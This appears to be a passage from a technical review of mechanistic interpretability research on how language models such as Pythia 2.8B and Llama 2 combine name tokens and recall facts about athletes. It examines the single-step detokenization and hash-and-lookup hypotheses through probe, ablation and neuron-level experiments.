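Studies of other models suggest that attention first brings together information from the separate tokens and MLP layers then combine it. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, measured attention in Meta's Llama 2 7B for 5,571 two-token words. The second token attended strongly to the first in the first two or three layers, and this attention then fell by up to 90%. Kamoda and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of GPT-2's first attention layer without running the model. They found that its heads favour nearby tokens, whatever those tokens are, as well as tokens that belong together. If position has a similarly strong influence in Pythia, this would help explain why freezing the attention patterns had so little effect.

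Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the two steps by experiment. They took words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token, split them into two, and measured how closely the vector at the second piece matched the vector for the intact word. The split "po" + "or" produced a close match, while "err" + "or" did not. Since both end in "or", any difference at that position must come from the first piece, through attention. They then copied attention outputs from successful splits into failed ones with the same second piece. Copying the output of layer 1 alone moved the result 53% of the way towards the successful word, on average over about 6,400 pairs. For pairs of ordinary words such as "the cat" and "a cat", a comparable measure gave only 6%.

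They then used pairs with the same first piece, such as "folder" and "food", which both begin with "fo". Copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, but copying the MLP output of layer 1 closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in the first piece, and the MLP layer combines it with the second. The heads' effect came almost entirely from the content they copied, and exchanging their attention patterns made hardly any difference. This agrees well with the result of freezing the patterns in Pythia 2.8B.

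The result for MLP 1 looks different in Pythia, where removing it from the reduced model caused a drop of only four percentage points. This may be partly because the MLP in Llama's layer 1 receives the output of attention in the same layer, whereas in Pythia that output first reaches an MLP in layer 2. Busigin and Pinter also tested three other Pythia models, with 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion weights. In these, the vector at the second piece carried 60 to 74% of the relevant difference after layer 1 and at least 80% after layer 3. Some information therefore arrives after layer 1, which is consistent with the small loss the DeepMind team found when it removed attention from layer 2 onwards.

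Kaplan and colleagues showed that the model relies on MLP outputs to use a word that is split into several tokens. They split country names into two tokens and asked Llama 2 for the capitals, which it got right 88% of the time. Removing the MLP outputs that most resembled the full country name, in about 5% of layers, lowered accuracy to 41%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs lowered it to 74%.

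Kaplan and colleagues interpret this as retrieval from an inner lexicon, a store of words in the MLP layers. Busigin and Pinter disagree, because gradually strengthening the MLP output improved the match with the intact word smoothly, from 0.78 to 0.95, without a threshold. But this does not rule out retrieval, since gradually adding a stored vector could also improve the match smoothly.

Joining the tokens also makes each one harder to identify from the model's vectors. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes to identify the current token and its neighbours from a vector in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in early layers for both " Star" and " Wars". Most other tokens did not show this drop. The effect is clear on average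 but does not reliably identify individual words, and a score based on it recovered less than 2% of the multi-token words in the test documents.

Yet a model can often write out the name. Morand and colleagues gave several models only the vector from a name's last token, together with a trained vector that prompted them to reproduce the name. The best models, including Pythia 6.9B, reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. The one model they tested on random three-token sequences reproduced 9% of them exactly. These findings are compatible because a model can write the title *Star Wars* from a vector that represents the film, even if the separate tokens are no longer linearly readable.

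Morand and colleagues also provide some evidence for the multi-token embedding hypothesis beyond athletes. They found that a name was easier to reproduce from the average of all its tokens' vectors than from the last token's vector alone. For landmarks, however, the country was easier to read with a linear map from the last token's vector than from the average.

The representation forms better for some names than for others. In Morand and colleagues' tests, how well it formed depended more on how often a name appeared in training text than on its number of tokens. Kaplan and colleagues similarly found that Llama 2 could repeat 64% of multi-token words from a single vector taken from layers 5 to 7, but could not repeat about 23% from any layer. The DeepMind team filtered its athletes in a way that favours names whose representations form well.

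Longer names may also need more than a sum of table entries. When Busigin and Pinter split words into three to six pieces, the middle pieces passed on information from the first, and in Llama 2 it could take until layer 6 for most of that information to reach the last piece. MLP layers can change the information along the way, so information from different pieces may already be mixed when it reaches the last position. The method compares each split word with a single-token version of the same word. Most full names have no such version, so the method cannot establish how a model joins the tokens of a long athlete's name.

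## Does a single neuron recognise each full name?

In the effective model, MLP layers 2 to 6 must compute the AND of first name and surname. Most simply, individual neurons would recognise full names directly from the two tokens and write the facts about the person into the residual stream. Google DeepMind's team called this hypothesis single-step detokenization. They did not expect it to be exactly true of a real language model, but they stated it in a strong form so that experiments could refute it.

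### How shared neurons could recognise many names

Popular explanations of factual recall use a similar picture. In *How might LLMs store facts*, a lesson from the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, Sanderson and Sun (2024) describe a neuron that recognises Michael Jordan by computing the AND gate ReLU(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1). The −1 is the neuron's bias, a constant added before the activation function. The neuron's output vector adds "basketball" to the residual stream and could also add "Chicago Bulls" and the number 23. The lesson mentions the DeepMind team's work and warns that single neurons very rarely represent one clean feature such as Michael Jordan.

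Single-step detokenization keeps the AND gate but lets people share neurons. Each neuron responds to many athletes, and each athlete activates many neurons. A neuron for Michael Jordan and the baseball player George Brett could compute

ReLU(is_Michael + is_George + is_Jordan + is_Brett − 1)

The neuron's output is 1 for Michael Jordan and George Brett, but also for Michael Brett and George Jordan, because it computes (Michael OR George) AND (Jordan OR Brett). Whenever it is active, it also adds the facts about both men, so it raises the scores of both basketball and baseball.

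These errors can cancel out if every athlete has a different set of neurons. Suppose Michael Jordan's name activates three neurons, each shared with one other athlete: George Brett (baseball), Babe Ruth (baseball) and Phil Simms (football). Each neuron adds one point for the sport of each of its two athletes. Michael Jordan then gets three points for basketball, two for baseball and one for football, so basketball scores highest. The invented name Michael Brett activates only one of the three neurons, which adds one point each for basketball and baseball.

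In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proved that one layer of such neurons can compute far more ANDs than it has neurons. Each neuron in their construction takes input from a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it is active when at least two features in its subset are present. One reads off the AND of two features by averaging the neurons that take input from both.

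Suppose that a layer has 10,000 neurons, about as many as an MLP layer in Pythia 2.8B, and that each neuron has a one in ten chance of taking input from any given name. About 100 neurons then take input from both "Michael" and "Jordan". For Michael Jordan, all 100 are active, and their average activation is 1. For Michael Smith, only the ten or so that also take input from "Smith" are active, so the average is about 0.1. For Tim Duncan, it is about 0.01. The same 10,000 neurons can distinguish the million combinations of 1,000 first names and 1,000 surnames in this way.

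The proof covers the harder case in which the input features are in superposition. The number of neurons required then grows roughly with the square root of the number of features, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). Hänni and colleagues also showed that a wide enough layer with random weights already contains all these ANDs, so training would not have to build them from scratch. But these results apply to very large networks. Even without superposed inputs, the guarantee requires a number of neurons proportional to the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features. For 2,000 names, that factor alone is about 11 million, more than the million neurons needed to give each combination its own neuron. The theorem therefore does not establish that the construction works at Pythia's size, though it remains plausible because the typical errors in the example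 above are much milder than the worst case the proof has to cover.

The neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for compounds such as "social security" may work in a similar way. They describe an idealised version of this mechanism that needs neurons with large input weights and large negative biases, and early layers stood out for this combination in all seven Pythia models they examined. This fits single-step detokenization, but a neuron with a high threshold could equally be reading features that earlier neurons have computed.

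Under the strong form of the hypothesis, every neuron that matters reads the name tokens directly and contributes directly to the output, so a single large MLP layer could in principle replace MLP layers 2 to 6. The DeepMind team therefore predicted that these layers would work in parallel, that the same neurons would be used for every fact about a person, and that the neurons that write the answer would compute the AND themselves.

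### Cutting the connections between layers

If the layers work in parallel, no layer needs the output of another. Ablating a whole layer can't test this, because it would impair recall whether the layers build on one another or contribute independently.

Google DeepMind's team therefore ablated the paths between layers. For each pair of MLP layers, they replaced the earlier layer's output with its average, but only in the input to the later layer. The attention heads that extract the sport still received the original output, so any damage must come from the later layer's dependence on the earlier one. The team measured the probe's accuracy after layer 6, the full model's accuracy and loss, and how far the model's probabilities moved from their original values.

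Performance dropped significantly, most of all when the team cut the paths that start at MLP 2. Replacing the output with the output for another athlete, instead of the average, gave similar results. The loss and the probabilities changed much more than the accuracy, which depends only on which answer scores highest.

The result shows that later MLP layers use what MLP 2 writes, but not that MLP 2 recognises anyone. MLP 2 might be like the layer in the team's example that always doubles the surname's vector, and later neurons might have adapted to this. A neuron in MLP 3 could then recognise Michael Jordan with half the usual weight on the surname:

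ReLU(is_Michael + ½ · (2 · is_Jordan) − 1) = 1

Mean ablation removes the doubling, because the average over many surnames contains almost nothing of "Jordan". The neuron now computes 1 + ½ − 1 = ½, so its response to Michael Jordan falls by half, even though MLP 2 never combined the two names. The team therefore considers the experiment only weak evidence against the hypothesis. If cutting the paths had made no difference, that would have been strong evidence for it.

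### Nine facts about Michael Jordan

A neuron that recognises the name "Michael Jordan" responds in the same way whichever fact about him is being recalled. If such neurons supply all the model's information about him, a neuron that is important for recalling his sport should be equally important for recalling his team and college.

It was difficult to collect several known facts for many athletes, so Google DeepMind's team tested one man. They found nine facts about Michael Jordan that Pythia 2.8B could complete:

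- his sport (basketball)
- the state where he went to college (North Carolina)
- the year of his NBA draft (1984)
- his team (the Chicago Bulls)
- the team he owned (the Charlotte Hornets)
- the film he starred in (*Space Jam*)
- his league (the NBA)
- the year in which he represented the US at the Olympics (1992)
- his number (23)

They then ablated every neuron in MLP layers 2 to 6 at the token " Jordan", one at a time, by setting it to its average over the final name tokens of all 1,500 athletes. Each time, they recorded the change in the log probability of each correct answer. Where an answer had several tokens, they scored only the first, such as " Chicago". This gave each fact a list of about 50,000 effects, one per neuron, and they calculated the correlation between the lists for each pair of facts.

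The correlations were very low, except for a moderate one between the draft year and the Olympic year. That one probably arose because both answers are years, though the team had not predicted it and had no good explanation. Scatter plots did not show a hidden relationship either.

Sharing neurons with other people would weaken the predicted correlation somewhat. For example, a neuron that Michael Jordan shares with a baseball player interferes with the answer "basketball" but not the answer "23". But some correlation would remain, because neurons that are active for his name should still affect all nine facts, while the rest should affect none of them much.

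The result is strong evidence against neurons that write everything about a person at once. However, it covers only Michael Jordan, who is exceptionally famous, and the effect of ablating a single neuron is hard to interpret if other neurons compensate. Surprisingly, the effects on his sport and his league did not correlate even moderately, though a neuron that merely marked him as a basketball player should help with both. Either Pythia stores these two facts in very different neurons, or the effects of single neurons are so small that noise hides part of the relationship. The team reasonably concludes only that, if there are neurons that recognise Jordan, each one writes some of the facts about him but not all.

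### Where the AND arises

The remaining prediction concerns the neurons that write to L16H20, the attention head that supplies the probe. According to the strong hypothesis, these neurons receive the two names as separate signals and combine them with their own activation function. To test this, the team needed a measure of how much of an AND a number contains. They called it the non-linear excess. Let A mean "the first name is Michael" and B "the surname is Jordan", and let E be the average value of the number over all names of the given kind:

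excess = E(A and B) − E(not A and B) − E(A and not B) + E(neither)

The last term corrects for the neuron's baseline, since most neurons have an average far from zero. Subtracting the baseline from each of the first three terms removes it once and adds it back twice, so overall it is added once. The excess is zero for any number that is the sum of a first-name part and a surname part. It is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for a perfect AND and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for an OR.

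The ideal neuron ReLU(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1) has an excess of 0 before the activation function and 1 after it:

| Name | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 |
| Keith Jordan | 0 | 0 |
| Michael Smith | 0 | 0 |
| Tim Duncan | −1 | 0 |
| Non-linear excess | 0 | 1 |

If a neuron only passes on an AND from an earlier layer, its input is already 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for everyone else, so the excess is 1 both before and after the activation function. The change in excess across the activation function therefore distinguishes neurons that compute an AND from neurons that only pass one on.

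Google DeepMind's team calculated this change for every neuron in MLP layers 2 to 6 and every athlete with a two-token name. They combined about 100 first names with about 100 surnames. For each athlete, this gave one name with both parts, about 100 with only the first name, about 100 with only the surname, and about 10,000 with neither. They kept the neurons with a positive change, multiplied each change by the neuron's direct effect on L16H20, and added up the results. They read the direct effects from the weights. The sum is the part of the AND that neurons compute themselves and pass directly to the head. They then divided this sum by the total excess that reached the probe through this head.

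If single-step detokenization were true, this ratio should be close to 100%, but the median was about 23%. So for a typical athlete, more than three quarters of the excess was already in the inputs to the neurons that write to the head. The sum of name vectors that enters layer 2 has an excess of zero, so earlier neurons in these layers must have produced the excess in those inputs.

This also answers the main objection to the path experiment, which is that MLP 2 might only apply a fixed transformation to each name token, such as doubling the surname. That could explain why cutting the paths from MLP 2 hurts performance. But the result would still be a sum of two separate parts, with an excess of zero, so it could not explain why the inputs of later neurons already contain an AND.

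One of the debatable choices in the calculation concerned neurons that are switched off for all the names. Suppose the input to a neuron is −4 for Michael Jordan, −2 for Keith Jordan, −2 for Michael Smith and −1 for names with neither part. The excess is −4 + 2 + 2 − 1 = −1 before the activation function and about 0 afterwards, because all four outputs are close to zero. The neuron would appear to have increased the excess by 1, although it did nothing. The team avoided this by counting negative excess before the activation function as zero.

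This rule may discard some real ANDs because Pythia's GELU, unlike ReLU, gives slightly negative outputs for moderately negative inputs. A neuron could therefore output slightly negative values for Michael Smith and Keith Jordan but zero for Michael Jordan, which would separate the full name from its parts. Including such cases still left the ratio far below 100%. The team says it generally distrusts experiments this complicated, which rest on differences between differences of differences, but reports similar results from other ways of filtering and combining the neurons. The exact figure is uncertain, but an error that turned a true value near 100% into 23% would have to be very large, so the conclusion that much of the AND arises earlier is fairly safe.

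### What remains of the hypothesis

The experiments show that layers 2 to 6 build on one another, and that the neurons that write the sport rely heavily on ANDs computed by earlier neurons. This refutes the version of the hypothesis in which each important neuron maps the raw name to all the facts in one step.

They do not exclude single neurons that recognise names. The 23% figure describes only the last step before the head. Neurons in MLP 2 or 3 could recognise athletes directly from the tokens and write their sports, with later neurons only amplifying the result. The later neurons would then lower the ratio, because their inputs would already contain the AND. Some neurons do amplify in this way, including one in layer 5 that responds mainly to baseball players. Early recognition followed by amplification is therefore compatible with both the path experiment and the measured excess. To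 fit the nine facts as well, each recognising neuron would have to write only some of a person's attributes. Alternatively, the early layers may recognise no one in particular and only scramble the names into codes that later layers can tell apart.

The best evidence that single neurons can matter for a whole entity comes from another model. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched seven models for "entity cells", neurons that respond to one person, place or thing. For each of 200 well-known entities, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and chose the neuron whose activation at the last token of the name was strongest and most consistent across the prompts. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six of the 28 layers.

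They then multiplied a chosen neuron's activation by a negative number. A factor of −3 on Barack Obama's neuron lowered the score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test for this selective effect. In another experiment, they replaced the entity's name in a question with "X", gave this token an average entity vector and activated a single neuron. Among 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name, the right answer was in its top five guesses 63.3% of the time when they activated the entity's own neuron, and 1.8% of the time when they activated another entity's.

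These results suggest that one neuron can give access to several facts, which the low correlations for Michael Jordan seem to contradict. The choice of model may explain part of the difference, since the causal effects were weaker and less consistent in the other models that Yona and colleagues tested. The methods also differ. Multiplying by −3 makes a neuron write the opposite of its usual output, rather than just removing its contribution. In the experiment with "X", Yona and colleagues chose the activation strength separately for each entity, up to 200 times the normal deviation from the average, and they acknowledge that this may make the results look too good.

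Entity cells also don't show that a neuron computes the AND of a first name and a surname. Many of the entities have one-word names, such as Paris, so there are no words to combine. The test worked less often for people (26 of 48) than for places (56 of 82). The search also chose the same neuron for "Madrid" and "Atlético de Madrid", and the same one for "Troy" and "Helen of Troy", so these neurons may respond to the last word rather than the full name.

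Obama's neuron, however, still ranked first for most misspellings and variants of his name, which suggests that it responds to the person rather than to an exact pair of tokens. But earlier neurons may already have recognised him, and Obama's neuron may only respond to their output. The experiments with misspellings and negative factors cannot show whether this is the case. Testing it would require comparing the neuron's non-linear excess before and after the activation function, using names that share only "Barack" or only "Obama".

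## Do early layers scramble names so that later layers can look them up?

After single-step detokenization failed, Google DeepMind's team considered a second hypothesis, called hash and lookup. Under this hypothesis, the first MLP layers turn each name into a code that looks random and barely overlaps with the code of any other name, and later layers map these codes to facts. This would explain why layers 2 to 6 build on one another, and why the neurons that write the sport receive inputs that already contain an AND. Different neurons could also look up different facts. For example, one neuron could respond to the codes of all basketball players, and another to the codes of everyone who played for a team in Chicago. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with the low correlations between the nine facts about Michael Jordan.

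### Why the sum of two names is hard to look up

The simplest lookup would use one neuron per sport. A baseball neuron's input weights could be the sum of all baseball players' vectors, so that the neuron responds to any name whose vector overlaps with theirs.

This works badly if each name's vector is the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector. Suppose every first name and every surname has its own vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. The neuron's response to a name is then the number of baseball players with that first name plus the number with that surname. If 20 baseball players are called Mike, but only one is called Babe and one Ruth, the response is 2 for Babe Ruth and at least 20 for any basketball player called Mike. Lower weights for common names would help, but the four-name equation means the neuron would still respond to some recombined names.

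Now suppose that earlier layers have given every full name its own code, perpendicular to all other codes. If the neuron's weights are the sum of the baseball players' codes, its response is 1 for each baseball player and 0 for everyone else. It no longer matters that Michael Jordan and Michael Smith share a first name, because their codes are perpendicular.

Because there are more names than dimensions, the codes can only be nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in 2,560 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√2560, or 0.02. For a neuron that covers 500 baseball players, these overlaps add up to a typical error of about √500 × 0.02 = 0.44. With a threshold of 0.5, the neuron would misclassify roughly one athlete in eight. If five neurons covered 100 players each, the typical error would fall to 0.2 and mistakes would be much rarer.

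The word "hash" comes from computer science, where a hash function turns any input into a random-looking output, so even similar inputs get unrelated outputs. Under this hypothesis, the lookup holds all the facts, and hashing requires no knowledge of sport. Google DeepMind's team expected even an MLP with random weights to hash fairly well, because it only has to drown out the existing structure.

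The strong form of the hypothesis therefore predicts that the hashing layers treat "Michael Jordan" and the invented "Michael Duncan" alike. It also predicts a sharp boundary, with the sport unreadable while the model is only producing codes and readable once the lookup begins. *Fact Finding* (2023), the project overview by Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind, counts MLP layers 2 to 4 as hashing layers, which leaves layers 5 and 6 for the lookup.

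The team did not expect the strong form to be exactly true. Even if a model had learned pure hash and lookup, further training would probably change the hashing layers too, making the codes of known people more prominent and more distinct.

### The sport becomes readable gradually

Google DeepMind's team looked for the boundary by training a linear probe on the residual stream after each layer of the effective model. They trained on 80% of the two-token names and tested on the other 20%, and repeated this with ten different splits because the small sample made the results noisy. A probe can only succeed on athletes it has not seen if the vectors of athletes in the same sport have something in common, which random codes would not.

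Accuracy rose fairly smoothly through the supposed hashing layers, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. Probes on the full model gave similar results. The early layers therefore do more than produce codes independent of the facts. The larger step suggests that layer 5 partly specialises in lookup. A single neuron that responds to baseball players explains only part of this step.

The evidence against the strong form is that the probe's accuracy rises before layer 5, from about 50% on the summed name tokens. The 50% itself is consistent with the strong form, because that information comes from the tokens themselves and a probe could still use it after a layer had added random codes.

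However, a smooth average can hide sudden changes. If a fifth of the athletes became recognisable at each of five layers, average accuracy would rise in even steps, even though the model recognised each athlete at a single layer. The probe results rule out one boundary shared by all athletes, but each athlete could still have a sharp boundary, with the layer varying between athletes.

*Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) found a similar gradual pattern in very different tasks. Dankers and Titov trained four small 12-layer language models on 12 classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They mislabelled 15% of the training examples, and the models could learn those wrong labels only by memorising them. They then replaced some layers with the corresponding layers from a model trained on the correct labels, or reset those layers and retrained them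 on correctly labelled examples.

In most cases, changing any single layer made the model forget fewer than 15% of the wrong labels, so they were not stored in one layer. In two tasks that Dankers and Titov examined closely, removing the wrong labels completely required changes to 7 to 10 of the 12 layers. They also found that the vectors of mislabelled examples moved gradually from the typical vector of their true class towards that of the wrong class, starting in the first layers.

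Early layers mattered more overall, although later layers played a larger part in tasks where the model generalised well to new examples. Dankers and Titov caution that models may not memorise wrong labels in the same way as facts. They also averaged their results over the mislabelled examples, which could hide sudden changes in individual examples, just as averaging over athletes could.

Early layers also matter when Pythia memorises whole passages. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied text that models with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights could continue word for word. The lower layers were the most involved in both memorising and forgetting these passages. But reciting a passage differs from recalling a fact about a name, so this is stronger evidence for the importance of early layers than for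 any particular mechanism.

### Known and unknown names

To test whether early layers treat all names alike, the DeepMind team paired every single-token first name in their sample with every single-token surname. They divided the pairs into known and unknown names and measured the length of each MLP layer's output vector. Known names produced noticeably longer vectors. Some names they counted as unknown probably belong to well-known people, but such mistakes would shrink the difference between the groups, so they cannot easily explain it.

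The difference was already present in MLP 1, which surprised the team because the effective model works without that layer. They found that MLP 1 seems to affect whether later attention heads attend to the name. It may help these heads detect that a name belongs to an athlete, without helping to determine the sport.

This contradicts the strong form of the hypothesis, but a vector's length doesn't show what it contains. A longer output for "Michael Jordan" could contain facts about him or just a stronger version of his code. Nanda and colleagues call the evidence weak because a model might have a more efficient way to hash names it often encounters. The early layers could then respond differently to familiar names while still mainly producing codes.

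The entity cells in the early layers of Qwen2.5-7B are harder to reconcile with pure hashing. Yona and colleagues found that the same neuron often responded to an entity's acronym or to its name in another language, whereas a pure hash would give these variants unrelated codes. This suggests that Qwen's early layers do more than hash names, though Pythia's may work differently.

### How far the layers break the sum

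The main evidence for a partial form of the hypothesis comes from a test of the four-name equation. If an MLP layer's output were the sum of a first-name part and a surname part, the midpoint between the outputs for two real players, Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, would be the same as the midpoint between the outputs for two invented names, Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, because both pairs contain the same first names and surnames.

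Google DeepMind's team therefore measured the distance between these midpoints. Let A and B be two known names, C and D the names that result from swapping their surnames, and m the output of the layer. The distance is

d = |m(A) + m(B) − m(C) − m(D)| / 2

To judge whether a distance was large, they divided it by the distance they got with arbitrary unknown names in place of C and D. A result of 0 means the layer preserves the sum perfectly, and 1 means it breaks the sum completely, so that Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan are no closer to the two real players than unrelated names are.

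Most MLP layers scored between 60 and 70%, and MLP 2 scored slightly lower than the others. The team also applied the measure to the residual stream of the effective model. The input to layer 2 is a sum, so it scores 0% by definition. The residual stream reached about 30% after layer 2 and 50% after layer 6. It scores lower than the MLP outputs because it still contains the original sum.

These percentages compare distances, so they make the change look larger than it is. Suppose each vector has a first-name part, a surname part and a part unique to the full name, all perpendicular. In the swapped names, the first two parts cancel and only the unique part remains, while the comparison with unrelated names keeps all three. Squaring each percentage then gives the unique part's share of the squared length, ignoring anything that all names have in common. By this estimate, the unique part makes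 up 36 to 49% of the MLP outputs. In the residual stream, it grows from 9% after layer 2 to 25% after layer 6. Most of what distinguishes one name from another would still be the sum of the first-name and surname parts.

Any non-linear layer breaks a sum to some extent, so the team repeated the test after randomly shuffling the weights and biases of the MLP layers. The shuffled layers scored only 20 to 40%. The team concludes that the model uses its MLP layers to break linear structure. Training did make the layers break sums more than shuffled ones do, but this could be a side effect of other computations. For example, any neuron that detects "Michael" and "Jordan" together breaks the sum, whatever the model uses it for.

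In another control, the team started from pairs of unknown names and swapped their surnames, which made no significant difference to the results. This control matters because the outputs for known athletes contain facts that the outputs for invented names lack, so lookup alone could have moved the midpoints apart. The result shows that the layers also separate name combinations when the model has no facts to look up, as hashing predicts.

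Google DeepMind's team finds this unsurprising and takes it as evidence that hashing takes place, but not that the early layers do nothing else. They think it implies more generally that features that start out separate will interfere with each other more and more as they pass through the layers. For example, if a model represents "this is a mathematical text" and "this token is 'the'", an MLP layer may produce a feature for "the" in mathematical texts even if no later computation uses it.

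### The baseball neuron

The best evidence for a lookup stage is L5N6045 (neuron 6045 in layer 5), which responds more strongly to baseball players than to other athletes. Its ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen baseball player activates it more than a randomly chosen athlete from another sport, was 89.3%. A neuron unrelated to baseball would score 50%.

The neuron also affects the answer by raising the score of "baseball" and lowering that of "football" through L16H20. When the team replaced the neuron's output with its average (mean ablation), the full model's loss on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284. When they set the output to zero (zero ablation), the loss rose to 0.559. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 85%, 75% and 57% for the right answer. Mean ablation is the better guide here because zero ablation also removes the neuron's constant output.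 A drop from 85% to 75% is large for one of about 50,000 neurons in these layers, but the model clearly has other ways to identify baseball players.

A neuron like this could be part of a lookup, or it could amplify an answer that earlier layers have found. An amplifier reads the same direction it writes to. The cosine between the neuron's input and output weights was 0.456, far above the 0.02 typical of random directions, which suggests that it partly works as an amplifier. Its input weights also had cosines of 0.22 with the direction that raises the baseball score through L16H20 and 0.184 with the direction that raises baseball relative to the other sports.

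To find out whether the neuron did anything else, the team removed these three directions from its input weights. Its score fell from 88.7% to 83%, so most of its ability to identify baseball players does not depend on the directions that the model later uses for the answer. This is consistent with a lookup from individual codes. However, earlier layers could also have represented "plays baseball" in some other direction, which the neuron then converts into the one that L16H20 reads. Removing three known directions cannot rule this out.

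L5N6045 is probably not a pure baseball detector. In a collection of Google News articles, it was active in passages about baseball and some other sports, such as cricket. On Wikipedia, it was active on "External" in the heading "External Links" and on " goal" in "football goalkeeping". The Google DeepMind team did not study this in detail, but suggests that the heading could have come from an article about baseball. A reader of its write-up proposed that " goal" might make sense because it shows that "football" means soccer, and the neuron lowers the score of American football. Both explanations are plausible.

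### An experiment its authors withdrew

The team tried to test directly whether the baseball neuron uses information about individual athletes. If the neuron looks up codes, its response to George Brett should depend partly on something unique to his vector. If it only amplifies a "plays baseball" direction that earlier layers have written, its response should depend only on what his vector shares with those of other baseball players.

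For each athlete, the team took the vector that the neuron receives and removed everything that a weighted sum of the other athletes' vectors could reproduce. With about 1,500 other athletes and 2,560 dimensions, this removed about 60% of the dimensions. The remainder was perpendicular to every other athlete's vector and appeared to contain only information unique to that athlete. The neuron scored about 60% on these remainders, well below its usual score but above the 50% expected by chance. One team member was initially excited because this seemed to show that the neuron used information about individual athletes. The project overview still mentions the result as a possible sign of lookup, but the detailed write-up calls it illusory and includes it only as a lesson.

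The procedure is flawed because it does not necessarily remove what athletes share. Suppose every baseball player's vector is the same "plays baseball" direction plus random noise. In three dimensions, let the shared direction be (1, 0, 0), and let two players have the vectors (1, ½, 0) and (1, 0, ½). Weighted sums of these two vectors form a plane that does not contain (1, 0, 0). If a third player's vector is (1, 0, 0), its part perpendicular to the plane is (1/9, −2/9, −2/9). The first number is still positive, so a neuron that reads only the shared direction would still respond.

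A larger sample does not solve the problem, because each new vector adds its own noise. Suppose that 500 of 1,500 athletes play baseball, that the athletes' vectors have 2,560 dimensions with equal, independent noise in each, and that a neuron using only the shared direction scores 87%. By a rough calculation, about 28% of the squared length of the shared direction would remain after the removal, and the neuron would still score about 72% on the remainders without using any individual information. The vectors in Pythia are not this simple, so 72% is not a prediction for the real neuron, but the example shows that a score of 60% is no reason to prefer lookup over amplification.

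### Why the partial form is so hard to refute

According to the partial form of the hypothesis, the mechanism is mostly hash and lookup, but the early layers also contain some linearly readable information about the sport, which later layers strengthen considerably. Google DeepMind's team thinks its evidence broadly supports this version but considers the version extremely hard to falsify.

The partial form of hash and lookup does not specify how much of the sport should be readable at each layer. A sharp rise in probe accuracy would have supported hash and lookup, but a smooth rise is also compatible with the partial form. The longer outputs for known names are compatible with it too, because it allows early layers to contain some knowledge of those names.

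The main alternative is that early layers gradually build up a shared "plays baseball" direction, without a separate hashing stage, and later layers amplify it. This would also produce a smooth rise in accuracy and a neuron that is more active for baseball players. Both explanations predict that the layers' output is not just the sum of each name token's contribution, because recognising full names requires non-linear steps. The control with unknown names favours general scrambling, but a layer could scramble names as a by-product, without any later neuron using the resulting codes.

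To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to measure how much of the final answer depends on individual codes and how much on information that athletes in the same sport already share. Both are parts of the same vector, and the withdrawn experiment shows how easily a method for separating them can fail. A good code also looks like noise, so researchers cannot search for it as they would for a meaningful feature. If they find no structure in the early layers, there may be none, or their methods may be unable to detect it.

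In a comment on Nanda and colleagues' overview, Roger Dearnaley proposed retraining MLP layers 2 to 6 on all the athletes and their sports, with one athlete's sport altered, while penalising any change to the weights. Repeating this for many athletes would show which weights change and how widely the changes spread. If the hash and lookup hypothesis is right, most changes should be in the lookup layers, since the code for the name could stay the same. Neel Nanda replied that such training cannot distinguish between editing the original fact and adding a new one in another layer that cancels it out. The weights that change may therefore be the easiest to adjust, even if the model stored the original fact elsewhere.

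## Small networks trained or built to store random facts

The experiments on Pythia 2.8B ruled out the strong forms of single-step detokenization and of hash and lookup, but they did not show what the neurons in layers 2 to 6 compute instead. Those layers store far more than the sports of 1,500 athletes, so a researcher who finds an odd pattern in their weights cannot tell whether it is related to sport. A toy model avoids this problem because it is a small network that only looks up facts.

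Google DeepMind's team also worked with toy models of memorisation but left them out of its published posts. Other researchers have since returned to the idea. In the simplest version, the network takes a pair of tokens and must output a label chosen at random for that pair. Token 7 followed by token 12 might have the label 3, and token 7 followed by token 13 the label 0. Knowing some of the labels doesn't help predict the others, so the network can only memorise them. Matching athletes' names to sports is close to this task, though the names give slight clues.

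Random labels also make the amount of information known. A table of N pairs with L equally common labels holds N log₂ L bits. For 1,500 athletes and three sports, that is about 2,400 bits. MLP layers 2 to 6 of Pythia contain roughly 260 million weights, so the athletes alone can be stored without any need for compactness. With a toy network, a researcher can keep adding facts until no more fit.

*Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025) describes a one-layer network whose paired inputs represent an entity, such as Michael Jordan, and a property, such as his sport or age. Each pair belongs to one of two classes. One assumption behind the network is that the entity and property are brought together at the last token before the lookup happens. Another is that real models use several recall layers only to have more neurons, with little interaction between the layers. Neither assumption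 fits the sports lookup in Pythia, where the sport is readable at the athlete's name before the model has processed the question, and where cutting the paths between MLP layers harms recall.

### Reducing a transformer to its lookup

In July 2026, Linda Linsefors and Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire AI, challenged others to write the weights of such a network by hand so that it stores as many random facts as a trained network of the same size. The rules forbid general-purpose optimisers, including gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce errors. They allow formulas and simple procedures, because the method is supposed to be based on an explanation of how the network stores facts. Linsefors and Bushnaq argue that anyone who understands the mechanism should be able to reproduce it without training.

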